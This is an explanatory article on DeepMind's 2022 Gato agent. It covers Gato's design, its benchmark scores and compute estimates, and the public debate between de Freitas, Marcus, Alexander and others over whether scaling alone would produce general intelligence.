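# Gato and the 2022 argument over whether scaling alone would reach general intelligence

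## What Gato was and how the argument about it began

Gato is a neural network that DeepMind, the London AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented on 12 May 2022. With one fixed set of weights, it performs 604 tasks by DeepMind's count, including playing Atari video games, captioning pictures, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. At most of them it was worse than programs built for a single task. Gato became famous in large part because Nando de Freitas, a research director at DeepMind and a senior author of the Gato paper, wrote on Twitter two days after the announcement that "The Game is Over!" and that the remaining work toward artificial general intelligence was a matter of scale. Within a week newspapers were reporting that human-level AI was close.

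Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though people in this dispute defined it more or less strictly. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its training data, computation and parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. By 2022 scaling had worked well for language models, networks that learn mainly to predict text, and the dispute was over whether scaling alone would lead to AGI. Many timelines, or estimates of when AGI will arrive, shortened that spring, including those on the forecasting site Metaculus.

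### How Gato worked

Most of Gato's training data consisted of recordings of other programs at work. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) lists 596 control tasks, in which the system has to act, such as playing video games, navigating simulated mazes, moving simulated bodies with joints and controlling a real robot arm. For nearly all of these tasks, DeepMind recorded the observations, actions and rewards of a specialist agent, usually one that had learned the task by trial and error. An agent named Muesli supplied roughly 20,000 episodes of each Atari game. The recordings for BabyAI, a grid world where the player follows written instructions, came from a scripted bot with information that an ordinary player lacks. The team found it useful to keep only episodes that earned at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score.

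The other eight of the 604 "tasks" are collections of text and of images with text. They made up 14.7% of the training mix, including 6.7% that was plain text. The remaining 85.3% was control data. Gato resembles a language model, but language was a small part of its training.

A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and other language models, processes a sequence of units called tokens. To train one on games and robots as well as text, Reed and colleagues put all the data into this form. They split text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000 and cut images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a small image network converts into the transformer's internal format. Button presses are already whole numbers. Joint positions and motor forces are continuous, so the team mapped each value into the range from −1 to 1, divided that range into 1,024 equal bins and numbered the bins as tokens,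 starting at 32,000. A motor command of 0.5, for example, falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Each moment of play consists of observation tokens, a separator, and the tokens for the action that the specialist took. An episode is a sequence of these moments in chronological order.

Training consisted of a single exercise: given the tokens so far, predict the next one. The network adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

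L = −Σ m(t) · log p(sₜ | s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to sₜ, the token that came next, and m(t) is 1 if that token belongs to a text or an action and 0 otherwise. The penalty is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows as p falls. Since m(t) is 0 for images and other observations, Gato learned to predict which word would follow or what the specialist would do, but not what it would see next. It learned by imitation, without playing anything itself, although Reed and colleagues point out that it could in principle be trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by acting and collecting rewards. Training took a million steps and about four days on a 16-by-16 block of Google's TPU v3 chips.

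At run time, Gato gets no label for its task, and many tasks look alike, so the team usually supplied a demonstration to identify it. In training, they had begun a quarter of the sequences with a stretch from another episode of the same task, and in the control tests they began with a successful performance. Gato takes the demonstration and the first observation from the environment as input and produces an action one token at a time. Software converts those tokens into a button press or a motor command, the environment advances a step and returns a new observation, and the process repeats. Gato can take in only 1,024 tokens at once, and a single image can take up more than a hundred, so in some environments the demonstration covers only a few moments of play.

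Gato had about 1.2 billion parameters, which was small for its time. The Decoder's *Deepmind: Is "Gato" a precursor for general artificial intelligence?* compared it with GPT-3, which has 175 billion, and Google's language model PaLM, which has 540 billion. Gato was kept small so that it could control a robot arm in real time. The arm takes a new command 20 times a second, and blocks keep sliding and falling while the network computes. Even at this size, running on the graphics cards in DeepMind's robots, Gato took about 0.01 seconds longer than the 0.05 seconds available for each command, although the team had limited its input to the current moment and trained it to produce all the tokens of a command at once.

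### What it could do

The most widely repeated result is that Gato performed over 450 of its 604 tasks at more than half of the expert score. The expert is the specialist that supplied the training data for the task. Its best sustained performance counts as 100% and random play as 0%, so if random play earned 100 points in a game and the specialist earned 1,100, a Gato score of 600 would count as 50%. Reed and colleagues ran Gato 50 times on each simulated task and averaged the scores. The scale does not use human scores. The 604 tasks include eight text and image collections that cannot count toward the 450 because they have no expert score, but the share is about three quarters with or without them.

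A count of tasks also hides large differences between one kind and another, which the averages bring out:

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Gato's average, as % of expert score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2 |
| DeepMind Lab (3D mazes and rooms) | 254 | 91.4 |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0 |
| DM Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 83.8 |
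| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0 |
| DM Control Suite (simulated bodies, exact positions given) | 30 | 63.6 |
| Modular RL (walkers and hoppers with varying limbs) | 38 | 62.9 |
| Procgen (randomly generated arcade games) | 16 | 60.8 |
| Block stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0 |
| Atari, second set of games | 28 | 57.8 |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9 |
| DM Control Suite (same bodies, camera images only) | 28 | 26.3 |

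DeepMind Lab accounts for 254 of the 604 tasks, and Gato averaged 91.4% on them, so they must make up about half of the 450. Most of the levels are hand-made variants of nearly the same map, though their designers meant them to test different skills, such as climbing stairs or using a tool. Gato's scores were less than a third of the way from random play to the specialist's on the main set of Atari games and wherever it had to control a simulated body from pictures.

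Atari provides the only comparison with people in these control results. Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 games, and more than doubled it in 11. This is compatible with Gato's low average in the table, because specialists often score far above people, and a modest fraction of a specialist's score can still beat a human player. A second network of the same size, trained only on Atari, beat the average human in 44 games. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, and said they had deliberately kept it small so that it could control the robot.

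In the robot test, the arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and ignore a green one, using five sets of block shapes that were not in the training data. Gato made 200 attempts with each set on the real machine, and its success rate ranged from about a quarter on the hardest set to about three quarters on the easiest. The average was about 50%, against 49% for an earlier imitation-trained model that did only stacking, according to *One Model, Hundreds of Tasks*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI. Matching that model is a respectable result for a network that also had to learn several hundred other skills, although both failed about half the time.

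Language was Gato's weak point. Reed and colleagues called its dialogue and captions "rudimentary" and conceded that its replies, even in hand-picked samples, were often superficial or false. In their caption samples, which they did not hand-pick, three captions for one photograph describe pistachios with coffee on the side, a bowl and a glass of liquid on a table, and banana bread on a white plate.

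### May 2022: the paper, the tweet and the headlines

In the Gato paper, Reed and colleagues proposed that scaling up and refining the same basic approach could produce "a useful general-purpose agent", and they expected performance on every task, including dialogue, to rise with parameters, data and computation. But they also wrote that no agent could be expected to excel at every imaginable control task, especially those far from its training data, and they described generalist models as still at the proof-of-concept stage. The paper mentions AGI in a remark about safety research. DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the announcement on the company's website, describes the training and the scores and does not mention AGI.

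The argument about AGI began on 13 May, when the columnist Tristan Greene published a sceptical opinion piece in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022). Greene thought Gato was possibly the most advanced system of its kind in the world, but not a step towards AGI, by which he meant an AI able to do and learn anything a human could. He compared it to a games console that stores 600 different games. He argued that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had built a system that could learn new things without training, so it was time for everyone to "reassess their timelines". He now put AGI beyond his readers' lifetimes.

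De Freitas answered on 14 May with a link to the column and a short thread, which The Next Web reprinted in full. He began, "My opinion: It's all about scale now!" and then listed what scaling involved: bigger and safer models, more efficient computation, better memory and new kinds of data. Solving those problems, he wrote, "is what will deliver AGI". That goes well beyond the useful agent promised in the paper. He gave no date for AGI and did not name Gato in any of the tweets. He wrote of "these models", and since he was replying to a column about Gato, readers naturally took him to mean Gato.

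Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published a rebuttal the same day he read the thread. The rebuttal, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, was the first essay in a new newsletter. Marcus took AGI to mean AI "at least as good, and resourceful, and wide-ranging, as human intelligence", and denied that scaling would produce it. He acknowledged that de Freitas might have chosen his words to provoke.

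Newspapers took de Freitas's words literally and attributed them to DeepMind. In *'The Game is Over'*, Cuthbertson (2022) wrote in The Independent that DeepMind "says it is on verge of achieving human-level AI". The story was out by 17 May, when Slashdot's *DeepMind Unveils 'Gato' AI Capable of Completing a Wide Range of Complex Tasks* quoted it. DeepMind had not said this, and de Freitas had not used the word "verge". Later in the article, Cuthbertson reports that a researcher asked de Freitas how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge must be unable to tell the machine from a person, and that he replied "Far still."

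Other outlets also overstated what Gato had achieved. The Australian trade magazine B&T published *The Robo-Pocalypse Is Upon Us!* (2022) on 19 May and credited DeepMind with having solved all the greatest problems on the way to human-level AI. In *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, written for Futurism, Al-Sibai admitted that DeepMind had made no such declaration about Gato, which leaves the headline without support. Some outlets also misreported the scores. By early June, Malay Mail (2022) was telling readers that, according to the company, Gato could outperform human experts in 450 tasks. In fact, these were tasks in which Gato scored at least half as much as an expert computer program. The Decoder understated the result when it wrote that Gato reached about 50% of expert performance in those tasks, since 50% was the minimum for a task to be counted.

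On 23 May MIT Technology Review published Melissa Heikkilä's article *The hype around DeepMind's new AI model misses what's actually cool about it*. Heikkilä blamed de Freitas's tweet for the "breathless" coverage and thought DeepMind had invited some of it by choosing the word "generalist". She thought Gato deserved attention because it learned many tasks together and could switch between them, which she called "a small advance but a significant one". AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier game-playing program, could learn Go or chess but had to forget one before learning the other. Emmanuel Kahembwe, an AI and robotics researcher, told her that the excitement was harmful because it left other research topics underfunded.

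Heikkilä also asked two of de Freitas's co-authors whether Gato was heading towards AGI. Jackie Kay said she tried to avoid such predictions, which she compared to forecasting the stock market. Scott Reed, who had led the project, said it was "very hard to predict, but, you know, hopefully we get there someday".

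## The case that only scaling remained

After "It's all about scale now!", the tweet, as The Next Web reprinted it, listed eight things to work on, only one of which was making networks bigger. Several of the others were problems the Gato team had already run into.

### What de Freitas counted as scaling

"Bigger" refers to the size of the network, which had been limited in Gato only so that it could control the robot. De Freitas did not expand on "safer", but the Gato team had warned that people may trust a robot too much because it seems human, and that behaviour that is harmless in one setting, such as fighting in an arcade game, could carry over to another. "Compute efficient" means getting a better network out of the same amount of computation. DeepMind had done this two months earlier with Chinchilla, a language model of 70 billion parameters. It outperformed Gopher, an older DeepMind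 model four times its size, with about the same amount of training computation, because it had learned from more than four times as much text. "Faster at sampling" refers to how quickly a trained network produces its output. Gato was already slightly too slow for the robot, so a larger network would have to sample faster to control the same arm.

"Smarter memory" addresses Gato's limit of 1,024 tokens. The limit is hard to lift because a transformer compares every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation for this step. De Freitas named one remedy, S4, a network design from 2021 that reads a sequence while updating a summary of fixed size, so doubling the input only doubles the work. "More modalities" means more kinds of input and output. Sound and video are obvious candidates. He wrote "INNOVATIVE DATA" in capitals without saying what he had in mind,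 but the need is clear. Text is plentiful on the internet, while recordings of actions exist only if somebody runs a game, a simulator or a robot to make them. The last item, "on/offline", refers to learning online, by acting, and offline, from stored recordings. Gato learned only offline.

This makes the claim more reasonable than the slogan. Even Marcus, in his rebuttal, granted that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough. It also makes the claim harder to test. De Freitas wrote that these problems still needed research, and some of that research could easily produce what other people would call a new idea.

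Oriol Vinyals, another senior author of the Gato paper, described many of the same gaps on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The models of the day could hold about 2,000 words in working memory, their weights stopped changing once people began to use them, and researchers usually trained each new model from scratch. Vinyals thought the field already had something general in its formula of training a powerful network on a lot of data, and he had tweeted that Gato was "not the end, it's the beginning". Yet he also told Fridman that "it still feels like more breakthroughs should be had". He and de Freitas seem to have agreed on much of what was missing but differed on what to call the solution. If some successor to S4 gave an agent a memory that lasted for years, de Freitas could count it as scaling and Vinyals as a breakthrough. The scale-alone claim, that existing methods will produce AGI without a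 new fundamental idea, depends on what counts as such an idea, which de Freitas did not specify.

### Symbols and the bitter lesson

In the second tweet, De Freitas dismissed an old objection to neural networks. Marcus and other critics of deep learning hold that intelligence requires symbol manipulation, meaning explicit operations on discrete items. Algebra is an example, since a rule about *x* holds whatever *x* stands for. They think designers will have to build some machinery for this into their systems. De Freitas answered that "Symbols are tools in the world" and that big networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them. On this view, words, numerals and computer code are human inventions that a network can learn to use from examples, as it can learn to use a game controller.

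The evidence in 2022 was mixed. OpenAI's Codex could turn English descriptions into working programs, although nobody had written the rules of a programming language into it. But GPT-3 added two-digit numbers almost without error and got only about one in ten five-digit sums right, whereas someone who understood the rule for addition would do much better on the longer sums. Gato adds little evidence for either side. It converts all its data into numbered tokens, but that is only a data format and doesn't show that the network reasons with symbols. Its most relevant result is probably its high score on BabyAI, though the instructions there use a small artificial language and the types of level were familiar from training.

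De Freitas ended the thread by writing that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, "is right". He did not say what Sutskever was right about, though Sutskever had long argued that large networks with enough data would succeed. De Freitas also wrote that he had learned the lesson a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks then at Google. He said Hinton had predicted "what was predictable with uncanny clarity", but did not mention a particular prediction.

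The appeal to Rich Sutton is more substantive. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which make good use of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, because computation keeps getting cheaper. In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion with massive search, after researchers had spent years trying to encode how grandmasters think. In Go, AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone and surpassed a predecessor that had started from human games. General methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. De Freitas called the lesson sweet, whereas Sutton had called it bitter because researchers dislike seeing their own insights lose to brute computation.

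The Gato team also cited Sutton's essay, and wrote that general models had tended to overtake specialised ones "eventually". That pattern is a good reason to favour a general method over hundreds of hand-built ones, but weaker evidence that the general method of 2022 was the last one needed, since the winning methods in Sutton's history kept changing. Sutton also named two techniques that scale well, search and learning, and Gato used only learning.

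### One recipe and three sizes

The argument is that one method has worked for text, images and control, and that its results improve as models get larger. Gato was tiny by the standards of 2022, so a much larger Gato should do much more.

Clark (2022), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in the newsletter Import AI that the "dumbest thing", scaling up, had been working surprisingly well for years. OpenAI had scaled up next-word prediction and got GPT-3. Computer vision researchers had built vast datasets and got robust vision systems. Now DeepMind had done the same for agents, although Clark described the result as "very preliminary". Reed and colleagues had presented Gato as an extension of language-modelling methods, which had needed little adaptation.

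In 2018 DeepMind needed a special technique called PopArt to get a single network to play 57 Atari games at a decent level, because games with large scores would otherwise dominate training. Gato learned ten times as many tasks without any such technique. This makes the advance look slightly larger than it was, because PopArt corrects for differences in the size of rewards, and Gato did not learn from rewards. It learned to copy recorded actions, so a wrong button press counted as the same error whether the game awarded one point or a thousand.

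The main evidence on the effect of size is one experiment, in which the Gato team trained three networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The largest was Gato itself. During training, they tested each network on control tasks from its training set and expressed the results as percentages of the expert score. They averaged these within each group of tasks and then across the groups, so Sokoban, a single task, counted as much as the 254 tasks of DeepMind Lab. After the same number of training tokens, larger networks did better.

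This is decent evidence that Gato was too small for its workload. The three networks learned from the same mix of data, so the gain came from the extra parameters. The Atari-only network's better scores also fit this explanation.

Gato's three networks do not show how far the trend extends. The largest is 15 times the size of the smallest, and GPT-3 is about 150 times larger again. If the three had averaged, to use invented figures, 45%, 55% and 61% of expert score, a line rising 15 points for every tenfold increase in size would pass within two points of all three, and so would a curve that levels off at 75%. At 140 billion parameters the line would give 94% and the curve 71%, and three measurements could not settle which is right. The scaling laws for language models rest on many more networks over a much wider range of sizes, and they predict the loss, which can keep improving beyond the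 level of a human or machine expert.

Comparing the networks at equal token counts also favours the large one, because each token takes about 15 times as much computation in the 1.18-billion-parameter network as in the smallest. The experiment shows that extra parameters help when the amount of data is fixed, but not that they are the best use of a fixed amount of computation. Because all the tasks came from the training set, the result concerns how well a larger Gato would perform tasks it had practised. De Freitas's claim was about AGI, which would also have to handle many tasks it had not practised.

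### What supporters expected from a larger Gato

Gato was less than a hundredth the size of GPT-3, and this alone persuaded many people that its faults would not last. It conversed poorly, for example, but only about 35 billion of the half trillion tokens it processed were plain text, while GPT-3 had been trained on about 300 billion. A network that small, trained on so little text, would have conversed poorly however good the method was.

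The most detailed forecast came from Gwern (2022), a pseudonymous essayist and early champion of scaling, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Writing two years after GPT-3, Gwern observed that the scaling curves had not bent, and that earlier researchers who trained one model on several kinds of data had the right approach but lacked the data and computing power. A successor, called "Gato2" in the essay, should be able to control robots, write code, chat, generate images, play games, and fill out web forms and spreadsheets. Gwern thought these abilities could reinforce each other. Given a text description of a new task, Gato2 might write the software that connected it to the task and then learn from the rewards. Agents might go overnight from one of the most troublesome areas of deep learning to something anyone could adapt to their own tasks.

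Gwern was less sure of this than the list suggests, writing that Gato2 "may or may not show emergence or remarkable generalization". The reason is that a network in training first learns whatever reduces its loss the most. A language model therefore learns a huge number of facts before it learns subtler skills, such as reasoning, that help with only an occasional token. An agent that must master hundreds of games and robots has even more specifics to learn before general skills start to help. If so, Gato's lack of such skills at 1.2 billion parameters would be only weak evidence against the method, but nobody could say how much larger the network had to be. Gwern also listed ordinary reasons why Gato2 might never appear, including a weak economy and most researchers' hostility to scaling.

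Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told an interviewer in the summer of 2022 that Gato could be scaled up massively and that the company was doing so.

### "Sub-human-level AGI"

Some readers thought Gato already counted as AGI. On LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a main subject, one participant in a discussion of the paper by Reed and colleagues asked whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, "albeit not superintelligent yet". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied, "Yes. Sub-human-level AGI."

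Kokotajlo's label contradicts itself under the usual definition of AGI, but it makes sense if one separates breadth from skill. A chess program is superhuman in a narrow domain, while Gato was broad but mediocre at most things. Someone who had expected breadth to be the hard part would conclude that most of the remaining work was to improve skill, which scaling had been doing for language models.

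Two days later, an essay on LessWrong adopted the label "subhuman AGI" and based a forecast on it. The author, who wrote it in a hurry at a workshop on AI timelines at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the term to mean a system that performs many different tasks only modestly below typical human level. The essay relied heavily on the robot experiments, in which Gato matched the specialist after further training on as few as ten demonstrations of stacking unfamiliar blocks. (The specialist had not trained on those blocks, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.) The author expected AI to enter the physical world over the coming decade, with self-driving cars solved and robots competent enough for households and fast-food kitchens. But the author expected no AI to pass a Turing test against a determined judge by 2032, and thought Gato had the same basic limits as GPT-3.

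Gato does not clearly meet even the essay's definition. It scored below the human average in more than half of the main Atari games, and its conversation was well below adult level.

The main objection on LessWrong was that Gato could not plan. A planning agent predicts the outcomes of various actions and picks the action with the best one, so it can handle situations for which it has no example. The objector said that Gato "just" did mimicry. Others replied that stacking blocks and playing Atari must take some planning. The objector answered that Gato had been shown how to do both. Another commenter argued that a transformer trained on enough sequences could learn to plan internally, and that fixed weights do not prevent a model from learning from its input, as GPT-3 does when a user gives it a few examples.

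Gato's results partly fit both positions. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player can push a box into a corner and never get it out, so success depends on thinking ahead. Gato reached 68% of the specialist's score, so it had evidently picked up some of what planning produces, at least for this kind of puzzle. But its training gave it little help with planning in general. The loss excluded observations, so Gato never had to learn to predict what it would see after an action, which an agent must do to compare imagined futures. (Vinyals told Fridman that the model also predicts the next observation, but the published loss leaves observations out.) The objector's counterexample was Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it.

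The objector expected a larger Gato with more demonstrations to keep improving steadily until methods with built-in planning overtook it. Even if Gato became generally capable, the objector argued, most of its intelligence would have come from the demonstrations rather than the algorithm. The objector added that planning might not require much innovation, since Dreamer already existed. This brings the two camps quite close. Someone who thinks AGI needs Gato plus planning, and that planning methods are already available, disagrees with de Freitas mostly about whether adding planning counts as scaling.

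### How large a Gato the money would have bought

With PaLM's training budget, DeepMind could have trained a Gato 106 times larger, according to a calculation by Lennart Heim, who studies the computing power behind AI. His estimate circulated in the LessWrong discussion and on Twitter. Gato's training used 256 chips for four days, or 24,576 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, Google's public rental price for that chip, this would have cost $49,152. That covers only the final run, not salaries, failed attempts or the training of the specialists that Gato copied. PaLM had used 8.4 million hours on a newer chip, at an estimated cost of more than $11 million.

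The calculation is simple enough to redo. Each training step processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and there were a million steps, so Gato saw about 5.2 × 10¹¹ tokens. A standard estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the network makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. For Gato this gives 3.7 × 10²¹ operations. That is about a third of what 256 such chips could do in four days at their theoretical maximum, a normal rate for a large training run, so the inputs agree with each other. For PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, the formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴, or nearly 700 times as much.

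The next step is to divide that budget between parameters and data. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had suggested about 20 tokens for each parameter. Substituting D = 20N gives C = 120N², and so

N = √(2.5 × 10²⁴ / 120) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹¹

| | Gato | PaLM | Gato on PaLM's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.18 billion | 540 billion | about 144 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.52 trillion | 0.78 trillion | about 2.9 trillion |
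| Tokens per parameter | 444 | 1.4 | 20 |
| Operations | 3.7 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The result is about 120 times Gato's size, compared with Heim's 106. A factor of 106 would correspond to about a quarter less computation than PaLM used, a minor difference for this kind of estimate. The table also shows that Gato, at 444 tokens per parameter, was far from the recommended balance and much too small for the computation used to train it. By the same rule, DeepMind could have trained a network of 5 or 6 billion parameters for the same $49,000, but Gato had to be small enough to control a robot in real time.

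The weakest input is the figure of 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind derived it from text, where the network learns to predict every token. Most of Gato's data was control data, where the network learned to predict only the actions. The many tokens that encoded images and sensor readings used computation but were not prediction targets. Nobody had worked out the right ratio for such a mixture, and it could be quite different.

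The data is a bigger difficulty. DeepMind's recordings of control tasks came to about 1.5 trillion tokens. If the larger network kept the same mix, 85% of its 2.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 2.5 trillion, would be control data, so training would go through the whole collection about 1.6 times. The amount of data is no great obstacle, because Gato had used less than a third of the collection and the specialists could always play more games. But those games would still cover the same 596 tasks. For a new task, somebody would first have to train a new specialist or collect demonstrations from people.

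Speed would also be a problem. If the time per command grew in proportion to the network's size, a network 120 times the size of Gato would need several seconds for each command on the robot's graphics card, far too long for the arm. Gwern expected that a large Gato could control robots only if each command used a small part of the network. This is again one of the efficiency problems on de Freitas's list.

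Opinions on LessWrong varied widely about how much scale would be enough. One participant guessed, with little confidence, that AGI might take a Gato a thousand times larger, trained on a thousand times as much data with a thousand times the variety. A sceptic agreed that such a system would be very capable, but saw a 95% chance that nobody would build even a version scaled up a hundredfold, because the training data would be too hard to produce.

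## The case that scaling would not be enough

The sceptics doubted that Gato would become an AGI however large it got, though few doubted that a larger version would do better than the first. Their reasons conflicted. Marcus thought neural networks needed added machinery for handling symbols. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought neural networks could learn symbols but had no good way to learn how the world works. The most modest objection came from inside DeepMind.

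### What Gato showed about new tasks

Murray Shanahan, a senior scientist at DeepMind, saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation, the ability to cope with tasks and situations unlike those in training. "Maybe scaling is enough. Maybe," he wrote in a comment reported by The Decoder, but he was thankful that DeepMind was working in several directions.

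A strong objection to the evidence is that Gato's scaling experiment covered only tasks it had been trained on. Reed and colleagues also withheld four tasks from training to test how well a 364-million-parameter version could learn them afterwards. An informative demonstration would not fit into the network's input, so they fine-tuned the network, or trained it further, on a small number of demonstrations. Earlier training on all the other data gave the best results in two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and assembling parts with a simulated arm. In a maze task it was no better than earlier training on mazes alone. In the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to learn better than any pretrained one.

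When the team fine-tuned all three sizes of Gato on simulated block stacking, the larger networks generally adapted with fewer demonstrations. Supporters of scaling could cite this as evidence that size helped here too, but block stacking was already part of the networks' training.

### Marcus and the errors of 1988

Marcus called the dominant approach to AI "Alt Intelligence", a term he credited to Naveen Rao, an AI entrepreneur. It meant using massive amounts of data, often recorded from human behaviour, as a substitute for intelligence. He did not object to the research itself, only to the "hubris" he saw around it. He called the belief that such systems needed only to grow "Scaling-Uber-Alles", a name he admitted was not entirely fair to de Freitas.

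Marcus's argument rests on the premise that some errors show a lack of comprehension, which more data will not fix. His main example was DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which could draw an astronaut riding a horse but failed when asked for "a red cube on top of a blue cube". He saw the same mixture of brilliance and incomprehension in Gato and in Flamingo, a DeepMind model that answers questions about pictures, and wrote that he would take his children to a neurologist if they routinely made such errors.

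Marcus connected these failures to two 1988 critiques of neural networks, one by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, the other by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", because people grasp both the words and the way they combine. A system that manipulates symbols by rules gets this ability automatically, but they argued that a network has it only if its training happens to produce it. The cubes pose the same problem, since "a red cube on a blue cube" and "a blue cube on a red cube" contain the same words and differ only in how those words combine.

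The 1988 paper also argues that a conventional computer with extra memory still runs the same program, while adding units to a network changes its connections and so makes it a different machine. New Savanna's blog post *Video about Yann LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence”* (2022) quotes this argument. De Freitas's "smarter memory" addresses a related limit, and Marcus conceded that it was perhaps the only item on de Freitas's list that drew on ideas about the mind.

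The cube example is weaker evidence against scaling than it looks. Marcus mentioned that an earlier OpenAI model did better on the same request. OpenAI suspected that the problem was DALL-E 2's design, which compresses a description into a summary that poorly records which colour belongs to which object. If so, the failure shows that size does not make up for every design choice, but it does not show that only symbols will help.

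Marcus also attacked the appeal to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson". He thought Sutton was almost right about the past but wrong to extend the lesson to the future, and called it "sheer inductive folly" to assume that success on a few problems guarantees that the same strategy will solve the rest. He also thought Sutton had overstated the past record, since people still wrote nearly all software, from web browsers to spreadsheets, by hand. His favourite example was Flash Fill, a Microsoft tool that takes a user's reformatting of one entry in a spreadsheet column and applies it to the others. It learns from that single example using classical programming techniques, and Marcus doubted that any pure deep-learning system could match it.

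He thought AI researchers should study how people reason, understand the physical world and acquire language, without trying to copy the brain. The Wright brothers, he wrote, learned something from how birds control their flight but did not mimic them. He thought the likely result was a hybrid of neural networks and symbol manipulation.

### Whether larger models removed the errors

The best-known reply came in June 2022 from Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger. In *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus shows that it fails at trivial tasks, a bigger model succeeds at them, and the critics find new tasks. To test this, he gave OpenAI's latest version of GPT-3 prompts that Marcus had published as failures in 2020.

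The new model got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strict the marking is. Alexander gave it four and a half out of six on the prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 had given the total as five, and the new model gave it as three. When asked where clothes left at the dry cleaner's were, the original GPT-3 had replied that it had a lot of clothes, while the new model answered that they were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander expected a larger successor to DALL-E 2 to fix that model's errors in the same way, and had a bet with a reader about it.

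In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the specific answers had improved but denied that the underlying problem had gone. He and his collaborator Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, also found a flaw in the test. Alexander had retried only questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed any answers that had become worse. Retrying only the failures also exaggerates improvement, because the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model gets each of 20 questions right half the time, someone who retries only the ten or so it missed will see about five "fixed", although the model has not changed. When Davis ran the full set of their GPT-3 questions, he found fewer absurd answers and some real corrections, but also some answers that had become worse, and a much smaller gain overall.

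The test also does not isolate the effect of size. Marcus identified the new model as InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by further training GPT-3 on human feedback. Much of the improvement over GPT-2 probably comes from scale, since GPT-3 is about a hundred times larger, but the improvement over the original GPT-3 may come more from the feedback. Marcus's own samples were also limited. OpenAI had not given him and Davis direct access, so they had tried about 150 prompts on GPT-3 and 14 on DALL-E 2 through other people's accounts.

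Alexander counted individual mistakes, while Marcus counted kinds of mistake, such as failures of physical or social reasoning. The individual mistakes kept disappearing, and GPT-4 later solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*. But one new example was enough for Marcus to keep a kind of mistake on his list. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same result, so the bet would not have resolved their disagreement.

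Alexander's second essay for Astral Codex Ten addressed the deeper disagreement, over what Marcus called a "cognitive model of the world". Marcus thought that pattern-matching systems lack such a model and will not acquire one by growing. Alexander suspected that enough pattern matching becomes one. He argued that the human brain starts as a fairly undifferentiated mass of neurons, learns simple patterns and builds more abstract ones on top, some of which eventually resemble logic. In the few million years since humans and chimpanzees split from their common ancestor, evolution had time to enlarge the brain but probably not to produce a fundamentally new design. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against the new model's 63%, and argued that nobody would conclude from the child's mistakes that five-year-olds lack some part of the brain that adults have.

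That comparison rests on one child and a difference of about one and a half questions. The argument from evolution is better, although a small change in wiring could have mattered as much as the extra size. Alexander was "close to 50-50" on the whole theory and mainly objected that Marcus treated it as already refuted. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about a hundred billion, while a rough guess, which he called irresponsible, put the brain at a hundred trillion. If performance had improved at each step so far, he saw no reason to be sure it would stop short of human level.

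### The odds each side gave

Alexander, one of the most prominent defenders of scaling in 2022, gave a 40% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would need no further "paradigm shift", apart from the minimum required for it to handle more than short pieces of text, such as sensors, ways to act and longer inputs. This is very close to the scale-alone claim, and the exceptions overlap with de Freitas's list. Alexander therefore thought it more likely than not that something new would be needed.

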